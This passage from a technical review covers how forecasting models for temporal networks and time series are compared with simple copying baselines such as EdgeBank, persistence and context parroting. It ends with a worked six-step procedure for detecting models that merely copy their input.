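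Yu and Ha then counted the test comparisons that LiFTER got wrong and a neural model got right, which made up 3% to 13% of the total, depending on the dataset and the model. They were most common when nearly the same signals were available for the real destination and the negative. On LastFM, the share was 11% to 15% in such cases, compared with 4% to 6% when the two candidates differed in at least three signals. The number of signals available made no consistent difference.

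One possible explanation is that neural models weigh one signal differently depending on another. For example, a recent contact might matter more if the pair usually meets at short intervals. Yu and Ha tested this by making the weight of each LiFTER signal depend on which others were present. The adjusted model succeeded on 55% to 73% of the comparisons that only a neural model had got right before, but failed on 3% to 12% of those LiFTER had got right. Its overall accuracy rose by 6 to 11 percentage points.

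This is only moderate evidence for the explanation. Yu and Ha describe the experiment as exploratory because they thought of it after examining the test results. They also fitted the adjusted model to historical negatives from the first half of the test period, so part of the gain may come from adapting to that kind of test. On Reddit, the adjusted model's overall accuracy rose, but for three of the four neural models, the share of comparisons that only the neural model got right also rose.

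### Recurrence as real structure

Colleagues keep emailing each other and airlines fly the same routes every day, so a good predictor should use this repetition. Pollard (2026) makes a strong case for this with *EdgeReMIND*, which scores each destination from counts of past contacts and the time since the last one, and learns separate weights for each type of contact. It has the best reported result on six of the eight datasets in TGB 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark. Some of these results had little competition, because the neural models ran out of memory or time on the three largest datasets. But on one of those, built from GitHub activity, EdgeReMIND scored 0.784 against 0.413 for EdgeBank, so how a model uses past contacts matters a great deal.

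The choice of negatives should depend on what the forecast is for. Poursafaei and colleagues point out that nobody needs to know that there will be no flight between the North and South Poles this week, but travelers want to know whether a regular commuter flight will be canceled. Random negatives mostly test the first kind of prediction, while historical ones test the second. The second kind requires timing information, which neural models don't necessarily use. *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?* (2025) found that the models it tested generally gave recent contacts no more weight than old ones.

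Shoppers, by contrast, rarely buy the same phone case twice, so historical negatives make little sense for recommending products. Yi, Peng and colleagues (2025) therefore collected datasets with few or no repeats for *TGB-Seq Benchmark*. They also scored new and repeated pairs separately on four older datasets and found that neural models did up to eight times worse on the new pairs.

The paper isolates the problem with an artificial dataset in which one group of users visits items 0 to 4 in order and another visits items 5 to 9. The model sees a user's first four items and has to choose between item 4 and item 9 as the fifth. EdgeBank can't choose between them because the user has visited neither. Eight neural models designed for temporal networks scored between 50% and 53%, at or barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while a model from research on product recommendation scored 100%.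 The test is somewhat unfair to the models that failed, because users in both groups act at the same times and nothing else identifies the items.

Past contacts can still help predict new ones. Qarkaxhija and Scholtes tested their small statistical model on seven TGB-Seq datasets, and on five of them it learned to count an earlier visit as evidence against a return. It predicted new destinations from where other sources had gone after visiting the same places. The model had at most 13 learned parameters and got the best score on 7 of 16 datasets.

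Fei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Link Prediction through Structural Proximity*, used an even older method, personalized PageRank. It scores each destination by the chance of finding a random walker there. The walker starts at the source, repeatedly follows a past contact at random and sometimes jumps back to the start. This would solve the puzzle with the two groups, since no path of past contacts leads from a user in the first group to item 9. A version that gives recent contacts more weight ranked first on 9 of 14 datasets, including several with few repeats, without any training.

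These results support the complaint in *HyperEvent* (2025) that EdgeBank has become too weak a baseline. On the YouTube dataset, where users choose whom to follow, EdgeBank's mean reciprocal rank is 0.02, which is what a tie among all 101 candidates gives. The best neural model in Fei and colleagues' comparison scores 0.59, far above EdgeBank but below PageRank's 0.71.

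## Time-series foundation models that copy from their context

EdgeBank predicts contacts by looking up old ones. A model that forecasts numbers can similarly find an earlier stretch that resembles the latest values and repeat what came after it. Some time-series foundation models often behave this way.

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on many series, such as electricity use, road traffic and sales. Users apply it to new series without retraining it. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes this as a change in the order of operations, because training comes before anyone chooses a series to forecast. The user supplies a stretch of recent values, called the context, and the model predicts the values that follow. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting when the series was not in the training data.

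Chronos, one of the models in the Dst comparison, works much like a language model. It rescales the context, rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels and treats the levels as words. It then gives a probability for each possible next level. Zhang and Gilpin (2024) report in *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems* that its training data had about 100 billion observations from 42 real and artificial settings. They noticed that Chronos often copied from its context.

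### Repeating the previous window

Before foundation models became common, researchers trained a separate network for each dataset. Many used transformers, whose attention mechanism lets each position in a sequence draw on the most relevant other positions. In *Two Steps Forward and One Behind*, Ughi, Lomurno and Matteucci (2023) objected that papers often compared these models only with each other. They added a baseline called persistence, which forecasts the next L values by repeating the previous L in order. The name usually refers to repeating only the last value.

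The comparison covered six datasets at four forecast lengths, from 96 to 720 steps, for 24 cases in total. The table shows the number of cases in which each model had a higher absolute error than the repeated window.

| Model | Cases lost to the repeated window (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Informer | 11 |
| Autoformer | 6 |
| FEDformer | 3 |
| Crossformer | 1 |
| Three simple linear models | 0 |

Informer was a leading model in 2021. The paper says Crossformer always beat the baseline, but in one of the published results its error was higher than the baseline's (0.449 against 0.389).

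The baseline could have been stronger, because its window often didn't match the cycle in the data. One dataset has a reading every 15 minutes, so 96 steps are one day, and repeating them gave an error of 0.389. At 336 steps, or three and a half days, the baseline copied daytime values into the night, and its error rose to 0.845. For daily temperatures in Milan, repeating the last 192 days put winter values into summer and gave an error of 1.718. Repeating the last 720 days, nearly two years, gave 0.496. So some of the transformers' wins were against a weak baseline. A seasonal naive forecast avoids this problem by repeating the last full cycle, such as a day or a year.

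### Context parroting step by step

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned the copying they had seen in Chronos into an explicit algorithm. It has no trained parameters, and the user chooses only the pattern length D:

1. Take the last D values of the context as the pattern to match.
2. Compare this pattern with every earlier run of D values, leaving out runs that end within the last D steps. The distance between two runs is the square root of the sum of their squared differences.
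3. Choose the run with the smallest distance.
4. Copy the values that followed it, up to the end of the context. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied stretch.

For example, suppose D is 3 and the context is 2, 5, 9, 7, 3, 1, 4, 2, 6, 9. The pattern to match is 2, 6, 9.

| Earlier run | Distance from 2, 6, 9 | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 5, 9, 7 | 4.7 | 3 |
| 9, 7, 3 | 9.3 | 1 |
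| 7, 3, 1 | 9.9 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 4 | 7.1 | 2 |

The closest match is 2, 5, 9, so the forecast is 7, 3, 1, 4, 2, 6, 9, and then 7 again. The persistence baseline would forecast 9 at every step. If the series falls as it did before, parroting predicts the fall before it begins, so it is not a reactive solution, even though it copies every value from earlier in the series.

Parroting is a nearest-neighbor forecast, so it has predictive value when similar situations lead to similar outcomes. In a deterministic system, two nearly identical states stay close together for a while. A single measured variable doesn't give the whole state, but by Takens' theorem, several successive values of it can substitute for the unmeasured variables under mild conditions. This is why the algorithm matches a pattern instead of a single value.

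Ecologists and physicists have used related methods for decades. Simplex projection, which Sugihara and May published in 1990, finds the D + 1 past patterns closest to the current one and forecasts one step at a time from a weighted average of what followed them. Parroting uses only the best match and copies a long stretch from it. Both work only if the series returns close to an earlier state. Parroting can't forecast a value higher than any in its context, so it fails on a series that keeps rising.

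### The test on 135 chaotic systems

Zhang and Gilpin tested the algorithm on simulated chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. It varies between systems, so they sampled each one at 30 points per Lyapunov time to make the results comparable.

The test covered 135 systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics, with 20 random starting points for each. Every forecaster received 512 points of context and predicted the next 300, or ten Lyapunov times, forecasting each variable without seeing the others. The competitors were Chronos, its successor Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE, Moirai-2.0 and DynaMix, a small recurrent network that its developers had trained on simulated cyclic and chaotic systems.

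Parroting had a lower percentage error than all six models and the lowest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here compares how often the predicted and true paths visit each region, regardless of when. The table gives results for four of the models from a supplementary experiment at the same sampling rate. Valid prediction time is how long a forecast stays within a fixed error limit.

| Forecaster | Valid prediction time (Lyapunov times) | Absolute error at one Lyapunov time | KL divergence |
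|---|---|---|---|
| Parroting | 2.15 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Chronos came closest, which makes sense if it often parrots too, but it needed about a million times as much computation.

Parroting's lead depends on the noise in the data and the length of the context. When Zhang and Gilpin added 10% noise to the series, parroting's valid prediction time fell to 1.04, compared with 0.89 for both Chronos and TimesFM, and the margins of error overlapped. With short contexts, Chronos did better than parroting. Zhang and Gilpin think this is partly because Chronos can continue a local trend, so parroting can't be its only strategy. Parroting kept improving with longer contexts, while Chronos could use at most 512 points.

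They also tried turbulence, heart recordings, electronic circuits and coupled oscillators. Parroting was clearly best on the circuits, with an absolute error of 0.083 over 50 steps, compared with 0.111 for Chronos. Moirai tied with parroting on the oscillators and had a slightly lower error on turbulence (0.382 against 0.403).

A longer context helps parroting because it is more likely to contain a close match. The distance to the best match is proportional to L^(−1/d), where L is now the length of the context and d is the dimension of the region that the system's path fills. If d = 2, halving the distance takes four times as much context. Since errors grow exponentially, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only about 0.7 Lyapunov times.

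Other researchers had found a similar power law when language models forecast dynamical systems. Parroting produces such a power law without any training, so steady improvement with more context is weak evidence that a model has inferred a system's equations.

### Drifting to the mean

Forecasts from TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt underestimated the swings of the chaotic systems and often settled quickly near the average, which is a different failure from copying.

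Zhang and Gilpin link this to the models' training losses. They describe TimesFM and Time-MoE as trained on squared error, which rewards predicting the mean. If a series is equally likely to be at a peak or a trough, the best forecast by squared error is halfway between them, even if the series is almost never there. Chronos-Bolt was trained on a quantile loss, which favors the median and has a similar effect. Chronos learns a probability for every level, so it can assign high probability to both the peak and the trough and low probability to the values between them.

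*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) illustrated the difference with series that switch between 0 and 1. When the switches followed a regular pattern, TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos gave similar forecasts. As the switches became more random, the forecasts from TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt moved toward the middle more than those from Chronos did.

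Flat forecasts make sense far into the future of a chaotic system, where nobody can predict the exact path and the mean has the lowest expected squared error. But parroting produced better short-term forecasts from the same 512 points, so the models that flattened early failed to use information in their context.

The training loss is a plausible cause, but this comparison doesn't isolate it. Chronos and Chronos-Bolt share an architecture and have similar training data, but they differ in how they encode their input as well as in their training loss. Yu and colleagues found that Chronos concentrates its attention on the most relevant part of the context, while Chronos-Bolt spreads it more widely. They consider this one reason Chronos is better at parroting.

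### The parallel with induction heads

Zhang and Gilpin compare parroting with induction heads, which other researchers had found in language models. An attention head is a component of a transformer that brings information from other positions in the sequence to the current one. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, an induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. (A token is a unit of input, such as a word or part of a word.)

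*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example A B C A B, where the head should predict C. The prediction takes two layers. In the first, a head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. In the second, the induction head at the final B searches for a position that follows a B, finds C and copies it.

The evidence for this mechanism is good in small attention-only transformers. Disabling the heads impairs learning from context, and the heads appear abruptly in training at about the time this ability improves. Larger models use more complicated mechanisms.

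Parroting matches several values at once and accepts an approximate match. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it could emerge from several induction heads working together, which might also explain why language models trained only on text can forecast numbers. The attention patterns that Yu and colleagues measured in Chronos fit this idea. However, Zhang and Gilpin compared what parroting and induction heads do and did not trace such heads inside Chronos.

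### What beating the parrot would show

Zhang and Gilpin write that a foundation model that can't beat parroting has arguably failed to learn the physics of the system. This is reasonable when the context is long and the series keeps returning to similar states. But beating parroting doesn't prove that a model has learned the physics, because Chronos beat it on short contexts, where continuing a trend may be enough.

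A tiny model called DynaBase shows how little it can take to improve on parroting. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, obtained it by simplifying DynaMix step by step. In its simplest form, it finds the point in the context nearest to the current state and computes

next state = a × (current state − nearest point) + the point after the nearest one.

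Suppose the current value is 6 and the nearest earlier value is 5, which was followed by 9. With a = 0, the model copies the 9 as its forecast. Applying this rule to patterns of D values gives context parroting. With a = 1, the forecast is 10, because the model adds the earlier change of 4 to the current value. If a is slightly above 1, small differences grow over time, as they do in chaotic systems.

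Hemmer and colleagues prove that with a = 0 every forecast ends in a repeating cycle, so parroting can't produce true chaos. Zhang and Gilpin had already acknowledged that parroting's forecasts are periodic, but pointed out that the copied stretch can be as long as the context allows, so standard estimates of chaotic behavior approach the true values as the context grows.

Hemmer and colleagues fitted DynaBase to 54 chaotic systems in two ways. Minimizing the squared error one step ahead mostly gave values of *a* below 1, closer to parroting. Matching the long-run distribution of states gave a typical value of 1.01. Small errors grew in the model at rates that had a correlation with the true rates of 0.90 for the long-run fit and 0.18 for the one-step fit. Training on squared error may therefore encourage copying as well as flat forecasts.

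A version with *a* fixed at 1.006 for every system performed about as well as networks trained separately on each one. A small change to a nearest-neighbor rule is therefore enough to do very well on these tests. Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing abilities that copying can't provide, such as inferring an unobserved parameter or predicting a kind of behavior absent from the context.

Newer foundation models still drift to the mean in some long forecasts. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems*, gave Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and DynaBase recordings of people moving, along with labels for the coming activities. DynaBase kept producing plausible running and jumping, while Chronos-2's forecast got stuck in a single pose. The KL divergence was 0.2 for DynaBase, 2.4 for TimesFM-3 and 7.2 for Chronos-2.

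TimesFM-3 nevertheless had the lowest average error on the movement data, about 19% below DynaBase's. On electricity use, its error was less than half of DynaBase's. These results come from DynaBase's developers and cover only three test windows per dataset. They suggest that making forecasts realistic and keeping their average error low can require different models.

### Naive baselines in current benchmarks

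General benchmarks usually compare foundation models with the seasonal naive forecast. For example, *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports the average percentage improvement over this forecast. Foundation models do well on such tests. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* lists three zero-shot models that each beat every statistical and neural baseline on average over the 97 tasks of GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark.

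Overlap between test and training data complicates these scores. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to test foundation models had never appeared in any model's training data. Scores can also depend on how much context a model receives. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) tested ten tasks with very long records and found that no model's overall score improved when the context exceeded the length used in training. Of the models tested, TiRex was the quickest to fall below the seasonal naive forecast.

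Someone also has to choose the cycle length for the seasonal baseline. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark of 187 industrial forecasting tasks from nine sources, including oil wells, a power microgrid and a tablet factory. They used a seasonal cycle only if it applied throughout a task, fitted within the 4,096-point context and was visible in the data. Otherwise they set the cycle to one step, which makes the seasonal forecast identical to repeating the last value. Their task lists imply that this happens in 161 of the 187 tasks.

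In the microgrid data, for example, a day of five-minute readings is 288 steps, so the baseline repeats the previous day. A day of ten-second readings is 8,640 steps, which is too long for the context, so the baseline repeats the last value.

The table shows absolute errors divided by those of the seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better and 1 is a tie.

| Source | Last value | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 | TimesFM-3 |
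|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, equally weighted | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Offshore drilling | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Metro train air supply | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Electricity meters | 2.05 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Solar power | 1.74 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

On the electricity meters, TimesFM-3's error is 30% lower than the seasonal forecast's but 66% lower than that of repeating the last value. For offshore drilling, the two baselines are the same, and all three models beat them by only 8% to 10%.

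Haugland and colleagues also scored the models' full range of predictions with the CRPS, the main measure in the second VIEWS competition. In the tablet factory, TimesFM-3 beat the baseline by 27% on absolute error but by 68% on the CRPS. The baseline derives its range from its own past errors, so part of the larger margin may come from the baseline's poorly chosen range rather than from better forecasts by TimesFM-3.

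The metro train result is the most impressive in the table, with an error 65% lower than repeating the last value. But Haugland and colleagues set some cycle lengths to one step because the machines' operating cycles vary in length. Context parroting doesn't need a fixed cycle length, so it might also do well on such data. Without it as a third baseline, it is unclear how much of the 65% reduction comes from more than copying earlier cycles.

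## A procedure for testing a new model

Six checks catch most models that copy their input or predict the majority. The first five need only the forecasts and the observations, so a reader can apply them to someone else's model, but the sixth needs access to the model.

1. Run a majority, a persistence and a seasonal baseline on the same test data.
2. Report the model's skill or scaled error relative to the best baseline.
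3. Score transitions separately, together with the false alarms between them.
4. Plot the signed timing error for each event.
5. Shift the forecast in time and see where it fits best.
6. Remove the last input and measure the loss.

Suppose a new model makes one-step-ahead forecasts of the earlier record, which has 1,000 steps and ten well-separated events of 20 steps each. The model correctly predicts six of the ten onsets and six of the ten endings, and it raises 15 one-step false alarms in quiet periods. At all remaining steps, it copies the last value.

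### Baselines on the same test data

| Forecaster | Errors | Accuracy | F-measure | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 200 | 80.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Copying | 20 | 98.0% | 0.950 | 0.94 |
| New model | 23 | 97.7% | 0.945 | 0.96 |

The new model scores slightly lower than copying on accuracy and F-measure. Its Peirce score is higher, but copying gets 0.94 out of 1. Scores that give events and quiet periods equal weight reveal majority guessing, but they don't reveal copying when events are long. The same is true of precision and recall.

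The seasonal baseline repeats the value from one cycle earlier. If an event began exactly every 100 steps, the baseline would make no errors after the first cycle, and the new model would be unnecessary. If the events came at irregular times, the baseline would be right only about 68% of the time.

The baselines have to go through the same scoring code as the model, because small choices in scoring can change the result a lot. *Persistence Floors* (Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman, 2026) shows this for world models, which predict how a scene will change, often as a compressed representation of the next camera image. One of the paper's models explained 97.94% of the variance in its target. Copying the previous representation explained 99.62%, so the model's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying.

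They then tested four published world models. One untrained network with random weights explained 54% of the variance under one normalization of the score and scored −0.57 under another. Its squared error was about 29 times that of copying in both cases, so the normalization did not affect the comparison with copying.

Adding a row for copying can also change the conclusions drawn from a published table. The paper on DINO-WM, one of the four models, ranks five methods by how much their predicted images differ visually from the real ones. On one task, DINO-WM scored 0.007 (lower is better) and the other four scored between 0.039 and 0.063. Surazhsky and colleagues found that copying the previous image scores 0.035, so only DINO-WM beat copying. Some of the others may have scored worse than copying because they blur their images when decoding them, and the gap between 0.035 and 0.039 could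 be noise.

### Skill and scaled error

The new model's skill score for accuracy is 0.885 against the majority baseline but −0.15 against copying. A common alternative is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*:

MASE = mean absolute error on the test data / mean absolute error of one-step copying on the training data.

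A MASE of 2 means that the forecast's average absolute error is twice that of one-step copying on the training data. MASE has no units, so researchers can average it over series measured in different units, such as sales and temperatures. It also works when zeros in the data make percentage errors infinite or undefined.

In a yes/no record, the absolute error is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. If the state changes at 2% of steps in the training data, as it does in the test data, copying has a MASE of 1.00, the new model 1.15 and the majority baseline 10.

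A model's MASE can be below 1 even if it didn't beat copying, or above 1 even if it did, because the denominator is copying's error on the training data. If events were half as common in training, copying would score 2 on the test data, and a model scoring 1.5 would be better than copying. Hewamalage and colleagues also warn that dividing by one-step errors makes long-range forecasts look bad. In the example, copying five steps ahead makes 100 errors and has a MASE of 5, so a model with a MASE of 3 would make 40% fewer errors than copying. Dividing by copying's error at the same horizon solves this problem.

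Skill against persistence has the opposite weakness at long horizons, where persistence becomes easy to beat. *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales* (Ahnaf and Sarkar, 2026) covers drought forecasts for the eight divisions of Bangladesh. The index, SPEI, compares rainfall minus potential evaporation over the past 3, 6 or 12 months with what is normal for the season, and a value of −1 or lower counts as drought.

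An ensemble of decision trees forecasting the three-month index three months ahead had the highest skill in the study, 0.439, but it detected none of the 119 drought months in any of five training runs. Persistence detected 22 of them, with 112 false alarms.

In a forecast three months ahead, the last known index and the target share no months, so a model gains little by copying. Persistence had about twice the squared error of always forecasting the test period's average, so that constant forecast would have had a skill of 0.50, higher than the trees' 0.439. Nobody could have known that average in advance, but the comparison shows that the trees' skill was not impressive here.

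For this reason, testers should report skill at every horizon, against both the average and the last value. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of airborne particles, instead summarizes each model by the longest horizon, up to seven days, at which it beats persistence. A model that beat persistence only at seven days would therefore get the highest possible score.

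### Transitions and false alarms

The main difference between the new model and the copy baseline is visible when transitions are scored separately from the other 980 steps, but not in the average scores.

| Forecaster | Onsets right | Endings right | Errors at other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 190 |
| Copying | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| New model | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 15 |
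| Opposite of the last value | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 980 |

The new model gets 12 of 20 transitions right and copying gets none. But the majority baseline gets 10 of 20, because "no event" is correct whenever an event has just ended. Onsets and endings therefore need separate columns. Errors between transitions matter as well, because a rule that always predicts a change (last row) is right at every transition and wrong everywhere else.

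The new model raised 21 alarms during quiet periods. Of these, 6 (29%) were correct and 15 were false, which is 2.5 false alarms for each correct one. Ignoring how well it predicts endings, the model is more useful than copying if the benefit of correctly predicting one onset outweighs the harm of 2.5 false alarms.

*PhysicsAgentABM* (2026), which simulates processes such as epidemics, computes its scores only on sequences in which an event occurs. This prevents a model from getting credit for predicting states that never change again, but it also leaves out false alarms in sequences without an event.

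Scoring how well a model predicts states is different from scoring how well it predicts changes of state. *DriveMotion* (2026), a benchmark of drivers' movements, measures how well models predict whether a driver's hands, head or torso will be moving. Carrying over the last known state gave an F-measure of 0.59 to 0.65, while states derived from the models' predicted movements reached at most 0.57. Much of the score for carrying over the last state must come from body parts that keep moving or stay still, so the F-measure doesn't show how well either method predicts the start of a movement.

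*Timesynth* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts of health signals, groups its test sequences by when the transition occurs relative to the start of the forecast. In some, it occurs 2 to 40 steps before the start, so the model has already seen it. In others, it occurs 2 to 40 steps after. A reactive solution can do well only on the first group. The test also measures how quickly a model reacts. At ten readings per second, a model that needs six readings after a transition to react is 0.6 seconds late.

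### Timing errors and tolerance windows

The timing error of an onset is the predicted step minus the actual step. For copying, it is +1 at all ten onsets. For the new model, it is 0 at six and +1 at four. At a horizon of h steps, copying is late by h, so a peak at +h in the distribution of timing errors is a warning sign. The distribution is more informative than its average, since a model that is five steps early half the time and five steps late the other half averages zero. Missed events and false alarms have no timing error, so their counts need to be reported next to the plot of timing errors.

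Many evaluations allow some tolerance, because a forecast that is off by one step can still be useful. But with a tolerance of one step either way, copying gets credit for all ten onsets. In the table below, a predicted onset is any switch from "no event" to "event" in the forecast. Copying predicts 10 onsets and the new model predicts 25.

| Scoring rule (F-measure) | Copying | New model |
|---|---|---|
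| Onset at the exact step | 0 | 0.34 |
| Onset within one step either way | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Any overlap with the event | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Whole event credited after one hit | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With a tolerance of one step, copying gets a perfect score and the new model looks much worse. The last two rules come from anomaly detection, where the aim is to notice that something is wrong and a short delay may be acceptable. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) uses both. It also uses a stricter version of the last rule, which requires the first hit within five steps of the start, but a one-step copy would pass that test too.

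For forecasts, the window should end at the onset so late predictions don't count. Some anomaly-detection scores instead reduce the credit gradually as predictions get later. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes one that weights predictions by how close they are in time to the event. Such a score could still give substantial credit to a model that copies its input when the forecast horizon is short.

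Allowing early alarms also has a drawback, because some false alarms will fall inside the window by chance and count as hits. If the new model's 15 false alarms were scattered at random and an alarm could come up to five steps early, the number of its four missed onsets counted as hits would average about 0.4. With a 20-step window, the average would be about 1.3.

Scoring a random forecaster with the same window shows how large this effect is. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) cites a case in which tolerance raised the score of random predictions more than the model's. In *Evaluation of Stress Detection as Time Series Events* (2025), random predictions scored above 0.7 under every window-based rule and about 0.5 under the ordinary F-measure, on a dataset where events filled 57% of the time.

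### Shifting the forecast

A persistence forecast is the observed series shifted later in time by the forecast horizon, as *Loop Current Extension as an Effective Delayed Dynamical System* (2026) points out for a slowly changing ocean current. Shifting the forecast earlier by the same amount should therefore make it match the observations.

| Forecast moved | Errors, copying | Errors, new model |
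|---|---|---|
| One step later | 40 | 43 |
| Not at all | 20 | 23 |
| One step earlier | 0 | 27 |
| Two steps earlier | 20 | 47 |

The copy fits perfectly after a shift of one step, while the new model fits best without a shift. But the new model's margin is small, with 23 errors unshifted and 27 shifted. If it had predicted only four onsets and four endings in advance, these counts would have been reversed, even though it would still have given some genuine warnings. The test shows whether most transitions are predicted late, so a best fit at a shift equal to the forecast horizon doesn't prove that a model only copies. The warping measure used for geomagnetic storms lets the shift vary over time, so it can reveal a mixture of late and timely forecasts.

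### Removing the last input

If the last observation is missing, copying has to use the one before it, and its errors in the example double from 20 to 40. If the new model predicts transitions from some other input, such as a pressure reading that falls before each storm, it would still get those 12 transitions right. It would predict the other eight two steps late, so its total, including the 15 false alarms, would rise from 23 to 31, clearly fewer errors than copying makes.

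A large increase in error when the last value is removed doesn't prove that a model is copying, though. In a first-order autoregressive series with a correlation of 0.95 between neighboring values, removing the last value multiplies the squared error of the best possible forecast by 1.90 and that of copying by 1.95, a difference too small for any practical test to detect. It also helps to train a model on the last value alone. If the full model is no better, its other inputs don't improve its forecasts.

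Blanking an input in a trained model shows how much that model depends on it, but the model may fail partly because it was never trained on blanks. Retraining without the input shows how much the remaining inputs can replace it. In either case, the remaining inputs can still contain the last value in another form, such as a moving average.

Ahnaf and Sarkar used SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs without removing any. For the three-month drought index, rainfall and past values of the index were about equally important (0.176 and 0.173). For the 12-month index, past values were about twice as important as rainfall (0.128 and 0.066).

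These figures probably understate how much the forecasts depend on the last value, because the networks predicted the change in the index and the last value was added back afterwards, apparently outside the SHAP calculation. Correlating the forecasts with those of plain persistence is simpler and avoids this problem. One month ahead, the correlation was 0.88 for the three-month index and 0.97 for the 12-month index.

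For systems that act on their own predictions, a closed-loop test is still necessary, because these six checks all use recorded data.

### Reading a tie with persistence

A tie can mean that a model failed to learn or that there was nothing more to learn. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) found a tie when forecasting the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They trained five linear models and 24 recurrent network designs on the last close and eight economic and technical indicators, training each recurrent design 30 times. They tested the models on 966 trading days up to July 2025.

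| Forecaster | RMS error (index points) |
|---|---|
| Copying | 53.16 |
| Best network design, average of 30 runs | 53.97 |
| Best linear model | 54.63 |

None of the linear models beat copying, and no network design beat it on average. Copying had a correlation of 0.997 with the actual closing levels, so a chart of any of these forecasts would have looked very accurate.

Stock indexes are close to random walks, and in a random walk no forecast does better than copying the last value. A trained model can easily do slightly worse, because it has to learn from noisy data to put a weight of 1 on the last value and 0 on everything else. The index rose from about 4,500 to over 6,000 during the test period, or roughly 1.6 points a day. But even knowing this in advance and adding it to each forecast would have reduced the squared error of copying by only about 0.1%.

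Sitaula and Opitz also averaged the forecasts of ten networks and used a Diebold–Mariano test to compare the result with copying. This test checks whether the average per-step difference between two forecasters' losses is distinguishable from zero. The better of their two ensembles had an error of 53.71 and a p-value of 0.25, so its difference from copying was not statistically significant.

They conclude that the test set lacked the power to show any meaningful difference. That seems too pessimistic, because their figures imply a 95% interval from about 1.5% less squared error than copying to about 5.6% more. This rules out the large improvements that other papers have reported, but not a very small advantage, which could still be worth money to a trader.

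Many of those improvements may come from how the models were evaluated. Smoothing the prices used for testing can lower the reported error by 10 to 20 points, and reporting only the best of many training runs can lower it by another 1 to 3. According to Sitaula and Opitz, a model with a true error of about 55 points can end up with a reported error of about 34. Without a persistence baseline, readers can't tell that the reported error is too low. In Sitaula and Opitz's own experiment, the best of 180 runs of the simplest networks had an error of 52.99, slightly better than copying, although every one of those network designs did worse than copying on average.

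If a series isn't known to be close to a random walk, a tie with copying needs more investigation. As with the late storm forecasts, the best evidence that a model failed to learn is another method that does better on the same data. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025) suggests estimating the lowest squared error any linear forecast could achieve, based on how strongly the past and future are related at each frequency. If copying is already near that limit, only a nonlinear method or a new input could do much better.

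A new model can also match copying in average accuracy but differ from it at many individual steps. In the worked example, the new model is right at 12 steps where copying is wrong, and wrong at 15 where copying is right. This split is consistent with equal accuracy (p = 0.70), but only the new model ever gives a warning.

### When there are few events

The example has a thousand time steps but only ten onsets, so it gives only a rough estimate of the share of onsets a model can predict. If the model predicts six of the ten, the 95% interval for its long-run success rate is roughly 31% to 83%. A model that misses all ten could still predict a quarter of onsets in the long run.

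Ten events can still be enough to show that a model has some skill. If the new model had placed its 21 quiet-period alarms at random, it would have hit 0.26 onsets on average, and the chance of hitting six or more would be less than one in a million. The test set is therefore good evidence that the model can predict onsets, but it is too small to give a reliable estimate of the fraction it predicts.

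These calculations treat the events as independent, which is often wrong. For example, two storms may come from the same solar eruption. Surazhsky and colleagues therefore resampled whole recorded episodes rather than individual time steps to compute their confidence intervals. One of their tasks had 1,024 test samples but only 21 episodes.

The 576 test values in the Bangladesh study cover only 72 months in eight neighboring divisions. Ahnaf and Sarkar resampled them in blocks of 12 consecutive months and kept the divisions together. For the three-month index one month ahead, their selected network detected an average of 42 of the 119 drought months, compared with 66 for persistence, but it raised fewer false alarms. They also compared the two methods on a score that divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. The network scored 0.08 lower than persistence, with an interval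 from 0.23 lower to 0.04 higher. This interval is rough because six years contain only six separate 12-month blocks.

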